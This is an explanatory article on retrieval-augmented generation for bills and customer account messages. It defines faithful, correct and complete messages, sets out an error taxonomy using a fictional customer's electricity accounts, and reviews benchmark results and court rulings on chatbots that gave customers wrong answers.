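# Retrieval-augmented generation for bills, statements and other consequential customer messages: grounding, faithfulness failures and their measurement

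## Account records, retrieval and faithful text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches material for each request, and a language model writes from that material as well as from what it learned in training. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use RAG when an answer depends on something no model could have learned beforehand, such as how much a particular customer owes. Utilities and telephone companies now use it to explain bills and answer questions about accounts.

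Conventional billing software usually produces the bill itself, multiplying metered use by price, adding fees and tax, and printing the table of charges. The language model writes the text around that table, such as a paragraph on why the total went up, a summary for the employee on the phone, or a reply to an emailed question. Here, a *message* is any text or speech a company sends to a customer, and a *record* is the structured data (fields with values) that the message should report.

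Even when ordinary software produces the table, the generated text around it can still mislead customers. If a sentence above a correct table wrongly says "nothing to pay until November", a customer may well rely on the sentence.

### Products in use

Companies vary a good deal in how widely they share a model's text, and the more cautious ones keep it inside the firm. *NYSEG, RG&E disclose $9,160 in CALL IQ AI charges* (2026), an article on the regional news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes a system at two New York utilities that analyses the calls their staff take and cannot change anyone's bill or account.

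Other tools brief the employee who then speaks to the customer. AEP (2026), a large American electricity company, is piloting Bill Analyzer, which gathers energy use, weather, rate changes and billing cycles in one place so that staff can see why a bill changed. AEP says staff can answer up to 80% faster with it. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, launched Billing Inquiry Manager for telephone companies. It points out a new charge or a declined payment, and the employee can then have it write a short billing summary. *SAP Bets on AI Agents to Tame Utilities' Most Complex Workflow*, from ASUG, the user group for SAP's business software, describes an agent that compares an existing, flagged billing document with the previous period and offers possible explanations for an increase.

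Other tools draft messages for an employee to send. Magic Ink, a tool from the energy software company Kraken, writes emails that staff can edit. Kraken's *Agentic Customer Service* reports that Magic Ink writes the first draft of 60% of clients' outbound emails, and more than two million emails a month. Kraken's *Supercharge your service* gives a lower volume, 1.2 million, and adds that 89% of drafts are sent without revision. Kraken's page about its client Octopus Energy gives the same 60% for that company alone, so it is hard to know how widely the figure applies. The 89% is even harder to interpret, since the drafts may have been right or busy staff may not have checked them closely.

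Some systems write to the customer directly. Octopus Energy (2026) reported that its assistant Arlo handled about 8,000 emails a week during a three-month trial, 4% of the customer emails the company received in the UK, on matters such as tariff renewals, payment dates and account details. Octopus Energy's *Arlo AI assistant* explains that Arlo signs its emails as a virtual assistant and that customers can reach a human by replying. CSG sells telephone companies a Bill Explainer that texts or emails customers a link to a personalised explanation of a changed bill, where they can also get live answers to questions and pay. A customer misled by a wrong explanation can therefore make a mistaken payment straight away.

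These are mostly the companies' own accounts. They show that the products exist and that some run at volume, but speed, volume and editing rates don't measure accuracy. Scale still matters, because if one Arlo email in a hundred contained an error (a hypothetical rate), 80 customers a week would receive one.

### How a model writes from supplied material

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Language models of the time stored a surprising amount of factual knowledge in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but that knowledge was hard to inspect or update. Lewis and colleagues gave a model an external memory by splitting a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever converted each passage and each incoming question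 into a list of numbers, then picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator received the question joined to a retrieved passage and wrote the answer.

In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here *z* is one of the top few retrieved passages and *y_i* is the answer's *i*-th token, a word or fragment of a word. For each passage, the model multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, each of which depends on the question, the passage and the tokens already written. It then averages the results across passages, giving more weight to those the retriever ranked as more likely to be relevant. The other version averages across passages at every token, so one sentence can draw on several passages.

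Suppose a customer asks for the September total, and the retriever gives the September invoice ($108.99) a weight of 0.9 and the August invoice ($91.98) a weight of 0.1. When shown either invoice, the generator writes that invoice's total with probability 0.98 and the other month's with probability 0.01. The right answer then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.883. The August total has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.107. The wrong month's total would therefore appear about one time in nine, even though the retriever ranked the right invoice first and the generator copied almost perfectly.

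Most systems today skip the averaging and put all the retrieved material into the model's input at once. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ordinary generation as turning an input into an output, *y = f(x)*, and retrieval as adding relevant outside knowledge to the input. By that definition, a database query for account 4471, September 2026, counts as retrieval even though it involves no similarity search, and it is the more natural choice for a bill.

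Early results strongly favored retrieval-augmented generation. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a much larger model without retrieval. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, and found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the same generator without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. Replacing the index with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining, which makes the method usable for accounts, since they change every month.

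They also found that when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still got 11.8% of the Natural Questions right by falling back on what it had learned in training. This is useful for trivia but hazardous for a bill, because a model that fills gaps from memory can also fill in a due date when the database query returned none, and the date will look like any other. That system is six years old, but newer models can still fill gaps this way. Supplying a figure makes it by far the most likely thing for the model to write, but doesn't guarantee that the model will write it.

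Software companies often call this arrangement "grounding", and their descriptions can overstate it. ASUG's *SAP Positions Joule as a Process-Native Copilot for the Utilities Value Chain* says that SAP's assistant answers a question about a bill spike from the customer's actual meter reads and rate schedule, and contrasts this with statistical inference about a plausible answer. It fairly describes what grounding adds, but the contrast goes too far because a grounded model still predicts its next token, using much better information.

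### Ms Lopez's accounts

The example throughout is a fictional customer, Ms Lopez, who has a home electricity account, number 4471. Her use is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a 5% tax applies to the sum of the energy charge and the fixed charge.

| Home account 4471 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 540 kWh | 612 kWh |
| Price per kWh | $0.14 | $0.15 |
| Energy charge | $75.60 | $91.80 |
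| Fixed charge | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Tax (5%) | $4.38 | $5.19 |
| Total | $91.98 | $108.99 |
| Status | paid 12 September | due 21 October |

Ms Lopez owes two more amounts, which are recorded elsewhere in the company's systems. One is a $35.00 payment plan instalment, due on 15 September and still unpaid. The company keeps payment plans in a separate ledger, so the instalment appears on neither invoice. The other is $64.30 due on her workshop account, number 4472.

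Suppose a customer emails to ask why her bill has gone up. Software must first identify her and the account she means. It then queries the billing database for the August and September invoices and, if designed to, also checks the payment-plan ledger. It puts the fields it finds into the model's input, along with her question and the company's instructions on what a reply should contain. The model drafts the reply, either writing the figures itself or inserting field names that software later replaces with the stored values. A few lines of ordinary code, a second model, an employee, or some mixture of these then checks the draft. The reply should go out only after this check, and a careful company keeps a copy with the exact records the model used.

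An error can enter at any of these steps. The database may hold a wrong reading, the query may miss the ledger, or the draft may attach the right number to the wrong thing (a binding error). An early error passes to the later steps as fact, so it helps to define "wrong" precisely.

### Faithful, correct and complete

The vocabulary comes largely from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave trained annotators 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by models and one by a journalist. The annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. They accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article, and they disregarded how well the summary read.

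The same test applies to bills. A message is *faithful* if the records and documents supplied to the model support every claim in it. A claim is one statement that someone can check on its own. The message is *correct* if it is true of the world, which requires the record itself to be right. It is *complete* if it contains every fact the customer needs for the purpose at hand. A message can easily have one of these properties without the others.

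Comparing a reply with the invoice cannot reveal a mistake in the invoice itself. If someone typed a 6 for a 5 in the meter reading, and Ms Lopez really used 512 kWh in September, her bill should have been $93.24 and her use fell by 28 kWh from August. A reply explaining that she used 72 kWh more than in August and owes $108.99 would match the record in every detail and be false on both points. The error needs to be caught earlier, in the billing process. The SAP agent that ASUG describes works on billing documents already marked as implausible, and a specialist can ask it for the history of meter readings.

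The opposite case is a true statement that the record does not support. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues was about the race for mayor of London and did not give the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which happened to be right. They call this a factual hallucination. In this field, "hallucination" means generated content that the source does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) similarly distinguishes contradicting a source from going beyond it. If an article reports that the American drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying that the regulator rejected it contradicts the article. A summary that adds a line about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine goes beyond the article, because a reader can neither confirm nor refute that line from the article alone.

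For Ms Lopez, such a line might be "September was unusually hot in your area". Neither invoice includes anything about the temperature, though the line could well be true and might even be helpful.

For messages about money, it seems better to forbid that sort of addition, even when it is true. Whatever the error rate, someone checking a message against the record cannot tell a true addition from a false one, because the record contains neither. Maynez and colleagues were inclined to allow unsupported material in news summaries if it was true and improved the summary, arguing that background knowledge makes for richer text. But in the models they tested, over 90% of the material that went beyond the article was wrong. Those models are long obsolete, and their error rate is not evidence about current ones.

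It is also less restrictive than it seems, because the company can add to what it supplies. If weather is worth mentioning, software can fetch local temperatures along with the invoices to support the sentence about a hot September. The data still wouldn't support a claim that the heat *caused* the higher use.

Omission is the hardest of these failures to see. A letter to Ms Lopez might read, "Your September bill for account 4471 is $108.99. Please pay by 21 October." The amount and date are true and match the record. She pays in full and on time, but she is still $35.00 behind on her payment plan because the letter left out the instalment. If the software never retrieved the ledger, the model had no source for the instalment, and checking each claim in the letter against the retrieved material would not reveal the omission.

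Completeness therefore needs a different test, based on which facts the purpose of the message requires. If Ms Lopez wants to know what to pay to bring her home account up to date, the answer has to say that she owes $143.99, of which $35.00 is already overdue. If she asks what she owes the company altogether, the answer also has to include the workshop account, which brings the total to $208.29. If she asks only why September cost more than August, the explanation doesn't need to include the instalment, though a company may still decide that any message about money should mention an overdue sum. People have to make that decision in advance because it can't be derived from the invoices.

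### Where the $17.01 comes from

September's bill is $17.01 higher than August's. That difference appears on neither invoice because it is a *derived value*, a figure calculated from fields in the record. A message that includes it can still be faithful, since anyone with both totals can subtract one from the other. Explaining the increase takes a little more work than calculating it.

Ms Lopez used 72 kWh more than in August, which adds $10.08 at the old price of $0.14 per kWh. The price also rose by one cent per kWh, which adds $6.12 across all 612 kWh. Together these add $16.20 before tax. The fixed charge did not change, so the extra tax is 5% of $16.20, or $0.81, and the total increase is $17.01.

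There is a catch, however. Nothing obliges anyone to value the extra 72 kWh at the old price. At the new one they cost $10.80, and the one-cent increase then applies only to the 540 kWh she would have used anyway, which makes $5.40. These two also add up to $16.20. In symbols, with *P* for price, *Q* for use, 0 for August and 1 for September, both lines are true:

P₁Q₁ − P₀Q₀ = P₀(Q₁ − Q₀) + Q₁(P₁ − P₀)

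P₁Q₁ − P₀Q₀ = P₁(Q₁ − Q₀) + Q₀(P₁ − P₀)

The amount that can shift between use and price is 72 kWh × $0.01, or $0.72. It exists only because both rose together, so there is no arithmetical reason to assign it to one or the other. It could also be shown as a separate item or split in half. Tax can likewise have its own line or be spread over the two causes, which would change $10.80 and $5.40 to $11.34 and $5.67.

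Each of these splits is faithful to the record, so faithfulness is no basis for choosing between them. But using more than one can cause problems. Suppose a letter puts the effect of the price increase at $6.12 and a chat reply the next day puts it at $5.40. Ms Lopez could reasonably conclude that one of them is a mistake, and she might dispute the bill. Mixing the methods in a single message is worse, because the parts no longer add up to the total. $10.80 for extra use and $6.12 for the higher price are each defensible alone, but with the tax they come to $17.73, which is $0.72 more than the actual rise.

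So the company has to choose the convention before a model writes anything, and apply it everywhere. Under the convention used for Ms Lopez, extra use is calculated at the old price ($10.08), the price change is calculated on all of September's use ($6.12), and tax has its own line ($0.81).

Real bills need longer rules than this because prices can change during a billing period. North Carolina Public Staff's *Understanding Your Electric Bill* gives the example of a fuel charge that changes every 1 December. On a bill running from 15 November to 15 December, half the electricity is charged at the old rate and half at the new, and the customer sees two separate adjustment charges. If Ms Lopez's price had gone up halfway through September, the increase would have applied to only 306 kWh and added $3.06 instead of $6.12, so a convention that assumes one price per bill would have made her explanation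 wrong.

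## How messages misstate the record

A company that has settled its conventions can still send out a wrong explanation of a bill, and a wrong number is only one possible cause. There are eight main types of error. The binding error has five forms, in which a correctly copied number is assigned to the wrong account, quantity, period, unit or total.

| Error | Wrong sentence | What the records hold |
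|---|---|---|
| Invented value: a figure with no source | "A $5.00 late fee applies." | No such fee |
| Miscopied value: a field with its digits changed | "Your September bill is $108.89." | $108.99 |
| Binding error, account | "Your home account balance is $64.30." | $64.30 is due on the workshop account |
| Binding error, quantity | "Your September total is $91.80." | $91.80 is the energy charge |
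| Binding error, period | "You used 540 kWh in September." | 540 kWh is August's use |
| Binding error, unit | "You pay 0.15 cents per kWh." | $0.15, or 15 cents |
| Binding error, total | "You owe us $108.99 altogether." | $208.29 across everything she owes |
| Wrong sign or direction: the right size of change, the wrong way round | "You used 72 kWh less than in August." | 72 kWh more |
| Wrong calculation: right inputs, wrong formula or arithmetic | "Your bill went up by 15.6%." | 18.5%, since the increase should be divided by August's total, not September's |
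| Unsupported cause: a reason the records don't establish | "You used more because of the hot weather." | Meter readings, with no reasons |
| Misstated policy: a company rule given wrongly | "The 5% tax applies only to the electricity you use." | It applies to the fixed charge too |
| Omission: a necessary fact left out | A letter on what to pay that gives only the September bill | A $35.00 instalment, overdue since 15 September |

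The unit error matters because, at 0.15 cents per kWh, Ms Lopez's electricity for all of September would have cost 92 cents.

Different errors can produce the same wrong sentence. September's energy charge ($91.80) and August's total ($91.98) differ only in the cents. If a reply gives $91.80 as the amount due, the model may have used the energy charge, or it may have used August's total and miscopied the cents. Ms Lopez underpays either way, but the two errors need different fixes, and an engineer can tell them apart only if the software logged which field each figure came from.

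The evidence of a policy error is usually outside the account, in a tariff or a set of payment terms. In this case, the invoice is enough to show that the sentence about tax is wrong, because 5% of the energy charge alone would be $4.59 and the invoice lists $5.19. But a reader couldn't use the invoice to detect a wrong sentence about how long she has to dispute the bill.

### A reply with three errors

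Suppose Ms Lopez asks why her bill went up and what she has to pay, and the company sends this reply:

> You used 612 kWh in September, 72 more than in August. Your bill is $17.01 higher because you used more electricity. You owe $91.98 by 21 October. You have nothing overdue.

It contains seven claims.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. You used 612 kWh in September. | Right | September invoice |
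| 2. That is 72 kWh more than in August. | Right | 612 − 540 = 72 |
| 3. Your bill is $17.01 higher. | Right | $108.99 − $91.98 = $17.01 |
| 4. The reason is that you used more electricity. | Wrong | The price and the tax also rose |
| 5. You owe $91.98. | Wrong | This is August's total; September's is $108.99 |
| 6. Payment is due by 21 October. | Right | September invoice |
| 7. You have nothing overdue. | Wrong | The $35.00 instalment was due on 15 September |

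Higher usage accounts for only $10.08 of the $17.01 increase. "Because you used more electricity" reads as the whole explanation, but it leaves out the higher price and the extra tax. Ms Lopez could easily act on it by cutting back to 540 kWh in October. She would then expect to pay $91.98 again, but at the new price the bill would be $97.65.

The amount is a binding error. The reply gives August's total, correct to the cent, as September's. She paid that amount on 12 September, and if she pays the same sum again by 21 October, she will be $17.01 short. The reply also says that September's bill of $91.98 was $17.01 higher than August's, which would put August's at $74.97. An attentive customer might notice that this doesn't add up, but few people are likely to do the subtraction.

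The statement that nothing is overdue may well start with a failure to retrieve the right data. The two invoices show one bill paid and the other not yet due, so a model that received nothing else could naturally write "nothing overdue". The claim is still unsupported, since the invoices don't cover payment plans. If the model also had the ledger, the claim would contradict the record. Deleting the sentence wouldn't be enough, because the reply would then omit the $35.00.

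Every figure in the reply either appears on the invoices or can be calculated from them with one subtraction. A check that only looked for each number in the record would find nothing wrong.

The number of claims in a message depends partly on how the evaluator divides its sentences. If "$91.98 by 21 October" counts as one claim instead of two, three of six claims are wrong instead of three of seven, and the share of wrong claims rises from 43% to 50% with no change in the text. The message contains an error under either division.

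### How people mark errors

Researchers in data-to-text generation, which turns structured data into prose, faced the same questions with sports reports. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid three crowdworkers to mark every error in 21 basketball stories that neural networks had written from game statistics. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test story, and four of the 18 who tried passed. The workers labelled each error as a wrong number, a wrong name, a wrong word, a context error, not checkable, or other. They found 418 errors, about 20 per story, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words.

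The systems that wrote those stories are long obsolete, so their error rates are less useful than the disagreements among the workers. All three workers agreed on 124 of the 184 wrong numbers, but on only 29 of the 80 wrong words, such as "strong" for a first half in which the team played badly. When one worker had marked nothing, Thomson and Reiter usually found that the worker had missed an error, even though the workers had passed a test and knew basketball. In the reply to Ms Lopez, a reviewer could catch the $91.98 and still easily miss the problem with the cause, which lies in the word "because".

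Thomson and Reiter also encountered an early form of the binding error. In their example, Solomon Hill scored 30 points with 6 rebounds and Lou Williams scored 14 with 1, but the story credits Williams with 30 and 6. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Their rule was to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, so here the annotator marks the name. Applied to bills, the same rule means that "In August you used 612 kWh and your total was $108.99" has one wrong month, not two wrong numbers. Marking the month also helps with diagnosis, because it suggests that the model was likely using the September invoice.

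They then used the marked stories to test an automated checker, which extracted facts from the text and matched them to the data. It found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It had particular trouble when the text gave a fact in a different form from the data, such as a half-time score when the data listed only quarters. The $17.01 increase on Ms Lopez's bill is also a fact of this kind.

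A context error is harder to identify, because the words are literally true but lead the reader to a false conclusion. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) gives the example "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", in a passage about the Grizzlies. He scored 15 points, but for the other team. A billing version would be "You have paid your August bill, and September's isn't due until 21 October." Both halves are true, but Ms Lopez would reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that she has nothing overdue.

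Thomson and colleagues don't count omission as an accuracy error in long summaries, because a 300-word story can't convey a thousand data points. A message about a bill needs only a few facts, so a missing one can count as an error.

They also ask annotators to mark any statement that is false in the world, whether or not the data covers it, partly because this is easier for people who know the sport and can look up the game. Ms Lopez's meter reading isn't on a public website, so a reviewer has little besides the record to check her bill against.

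*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) cut the labels to four: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. Its example of a misleading sentence offers a phone in black when the data lists black, blue and grey. For the study, 100 crowdworkers marked errors in texts that language models had written from weather, sports, product and other data. They found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts by three small open models, and in 61% of those by GPT-3.5.

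Those models are old too, but some of their failures are relevant to designing a billing system. When a record left out a unit, the models guessed it, which is risky if a wind speed could be in km/h or m/s. They tended to add facts of their own when describing the simplest records. When the prompt included an example record, they copied names from it into texts about other records. In a billing system, that could put one customer's details in another customer's letter.

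Kasner and Dušek also had GPT-4 mark the same texts. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers each marked about 21% of the words as wrong, but they overlapped on only about 6%. They agreed better on how many errors a text contained. This is a reason to count wrong claims or messages and worry less about exactly which words are at fault.

The four labels are still used, often without crowdworkers. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to apply them. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human annotators on this kind of task and found only moderate agreement, though the models made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers.

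### Sorting errors by cause

An engineer can't tell where a fault began from a list based on what is false in the text. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 7,500 questions about American company filings and manually reviewed outputs to sort the failures into thirteen types. Three types concern retrieving evidence. Four concern generation: hallucination, self-contradiction, excessive inference, and failing to combine several pieces of evidence. Four are financial: errors in rounding, errors in units, the wrong time period, and the wrong formula applied to the right figures. The other two are misunderstanding the question and making poor use of a long input.

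Several of these labels can apply to one sentence. One model gave two revenue shares correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years. This is a binding error, and it also turned a fall into a rise, so Jiang and colleagues describe it as both a time error and a false comparison. Swapping Ms Lopez's 540 and 612 kWh would have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues' error counts are probably too high, because three language models labelled the errors and a label counted even if only one of them chose it.

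On questions about change over several years, 35% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question. Models often summarised each year when the question was about the trend. Something similar could happen to Ms Lopez if she asks why September cost more and the reply only describes the August and September bills. Every claim in the reply could be correct without answering her question. Among the eight types, this would have to count as an omission, though the label doesn't fit well.

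Given the right documents, GPT-5, the best model tested, answered 44% of these questions correctly, compared with 86% for human experts. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models.

### Right number, wrong account

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, provides better evidence on current models. It tested three agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps, on 540 questions. The answers were in 2,163 documents about company accounts, executives' deferred pay and investment firms' shareholdings, mostly filings with the American securities regulator. Each agent wrote search queries, quoted the lines it needed, chose formulas for any calculations, and wrote a short report with citations.

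Software then extracted the numbers from each report and gave three verdicts on every claim it could score. A claim passes on *value* if the digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is right. It passes on *binding* if the number refers to what the report claims, with the right organisation, quantity, period, unit and scope. It passes on *support* if the source is authoritative and backs up both the number and its meaning. "You owe $91.98" would pass on value because the digits match the August invoice. It would fail on binding because the month is wrong, and on support because August's invoice doesn't show what Ms Lopez owes for September.

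Many earlier checks merged value and binding into one verdict, and FinVerify, another framework for financial agents, groups its checks under headings such as source fidelity and comparability. Zhu and colleagues keep the verdicts separate so that they can measure how often a claim passes on value and fails on binding, an error they call "right number, wrong account". Its rate is

r = (1/N) × Σ_i V_i (1 − B_i)

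Here *N* is the number of scored claims, *V_i* is 1 if claim *i* passes on value and 0 if it fails, and *B_i* is the same for binding. A claim adds to the sum only when *V_i* is 1 and *B_i* is 0. The two pass rates alone do not determine *r*. For example, if 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding, *r* is 0% when the same ten claims fail both checks, but 10% when ten fail only on value and another ten fail only on binding.

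| Agent | Claims scored | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Pass on support | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

The agents seldom miscopied a number. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% had the right value and the wrong binding. Part of that share comes from how NumTrace defines a binding error, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The definition includes correct arithmetic that gives the wrong answer because the agent chose the wrong inputs or formula, and some of those cases would be wrong calculations on Ms Lopez's bill. Without them the share is still 54% to 72%.

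The failures closely resemble those in the Lopez table. Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's total debt due within a year as $4,892 million, but that figure covered only long-term debt due within a year, and the total was $4,955 million. It also treated dollar amounts in a pay table as thousands of dollars, so $542 became $0.54 million. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave a figure for Microsoft's debt from a first-quarter report as the year-end figure.

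Totals across several firms were the hardest case. One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645. On questions like this, about 91% of claims passed on value but only 41.9% to 48.5% passed on binding. For questions about a single firm's holding on the same type of form, 87.8% to 100% passed on binding. In half of the "right number, wrong account" errors on group questions, the number given was one firm's own holding.

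To answer a group question, an agent has to work out from the filings which firms are members, then add up the right rows. "What do I owe altogether?" is the same kind of question. The answer, $208.29, is on no invoice, and a model can wrongly give the $108.99 from the September invoice instead. The group results cover only nine groups, so the percentages are rough. They may also be too generous, because a financial analyst checked 14 group claims that had passed the software's binding check and judged 11 of them wrong.

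A correct answer can also hide the fact that the model took it from the wrong document. Asked about a 50% limit in Apple's deferred-pay rules for 2022, an agent cited the 2024 document, which happened to have the same limit. Ms Lopez's fixed charge is $12.00 in both months, so a model reading the wrong invoice would still state the charge correctly until it changed.

These results don't give an error rate for bills, because they come from filings rather than customer accounts. The rules that determine what a number in a filing means often aren't printed next to it, whereas a billing database can return each field already labelled with its account and month. That should make many of these mistakes rarer, though NumTrace doesn't test it. Some of the errors also began with missing evidence. Retrieval was limited to six searches of five passages each, and in a separate trial with standard queries,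 that allowance found all the necessary passages for 57% of questions, and for only 10% of those about a firm's three largest holdings.

The pass rates also do not rank the agents, because the agents differed in how many of their claims could be scored and how many items they answered. The software could score only 1,454 of the 2,301 numerical claims that Claude Opus 5.5 made, but nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's. Those two agents declined to answer about 17% to 18% of the items, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 3%.

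The scoring software also needed a lot of repair. At first it gave Claude Opus 5.5 a binding pass rate of 70.8%. Zhu and colleagues checked 224 of the failures and found that 172 were the scorer's mistakes, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. After they fixed these faults, the pass rate on the same outputs was 93.8%. Even then, the expert review suggested that about one in five of the binding failures the scorer reported across all three agents were correct claims. A company's first checker for its own bills could easily have similar faults, so someone should read a sample of the failures before the company changes the model.

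## Which errors matter most, and who answers for them

Two errors of the same type, such as a single miscopied digit, can do very different amounts of harm. If a letter gives Ms Lopez's September total as $108.89 instead of $108.99, she underpays by ten cents. If it gives the due date as 27 October instead of 21 October, she may pay six days late.

A company can grade an error in a single message by what the customer would do after reading it, how much money or which right is at stake, and whether anyone can still undo the result.

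| Level | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | The customer does nothing differently | "August's energy charge was $75.06", about a bill she has already paid (it was $75.60) |
| 2, moderate | The customer acts on the error but loses little | "The fixed charge is $10.00 a month", when she is planning her budget (it is $12.00) |
| 3, serious | The customer pays the wrong amount or pays late, but a prompt correction can still repair it | "Payment is due by 27 October" |
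| 4, severe | The customer may lose a large sum, a service or a right before anyone corrects the error | A date for disputing the bill that falls after the real deadline |

The number of customers matters too. A $2 error is trivial in one letter, but in 50,000 letters it comes to $100,000. A simple rule is to raise the level by one when the same fault affects many people. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, similarly advises firms to fix problems especially quickly when an AI agent deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable customers.

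The faulty reply to Ms Lopez contained three errors. The first, a level 2 error, was attributing the whole increase to her electricity use. If she cut back to August's level because of it, her next bill would be $5.67 more than she expected, but she would still pay only for what she used.

Telling her she owes $91.98 is level 3, because she would probably pay that and leave $17.01 unpaid. If the company corrects the error before 21 October, she can still pay the rest on time.

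The grade for "You have nothing overdue" depends on the terms of Ms Lopez's payment plan, which are on neither invoice. If the company cancels a plan once an instalment is 30 days late, she would lose hers on 15 October, six days before the September bill is due, and the company might then demand the whole debt at once. That would make the message a level 4 error. If a late instalment didn't have these consequences, the error would be level 3. The grader therefore needs the payment terms as well as the account records.

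The reply as a whole should take the level of its worst error, which is 4. Averaging the three levels to get 3 makes little sense, because the levels are only a ranking and a level 4 error isn't simply twice as bad as a level 2. A company can still use the levels to set a separate limit for each one when it decides whether to release a system.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a wrong answer from a company's chatbot. It was decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked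 to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

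Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also said the right rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

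Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the flights. With the bereavement fare they would have cost $979.48, so the damages were $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal made it on written evidence, with no lawyer on either side, and other courts don't have to follow it. Hedley (2024), in a note to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that small-claims courts probably wouldn't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

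The tribunal also did not decide whether contract terms could protect a company, because Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them. Nor does the decision establish whether a language model wrote the answer, because the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

Ms Lopez would have trouble winning a similar claim over the $91.98. The amount was wrong and she relied on it, but she owed the missing $17.01 anyway. Her only loss would be what the mistake cost her, such as a late fee.

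### A German court on correct sources and false answers

A German judgment from May 2026 is closer to the problem of retrieval. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic whose two managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked about their qualifications, the clinic's chatbot answered that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it gave them two more specialist titles in response to two further questions. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the two additional titles do not exist.

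The clinic said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on material such as the clinic's web pages and FAQs, stored in a vector database, a common index for retrieval. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications. If the clinic's account is right, this was a faithfulness failure, because the chatbot's answers went beyond correct sources.

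The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic liable for the chatbot's false answers. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the individual answers. The judges replied that the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and had enough control over it. As proof, they cited the clinic's changes after the complaint. It had added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped.

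The court added that the clinic could reasonably have done this before launch, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications. It applied especially strict standards because the case concerned health, so a court might expect less of an electricity company. Even so, it is surely just as predictable that customers will ask a billing chatbot how much they owe.

The judges also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. In their view, many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. They left open whether a company would be liable for answers that a user provoked with a leading question.

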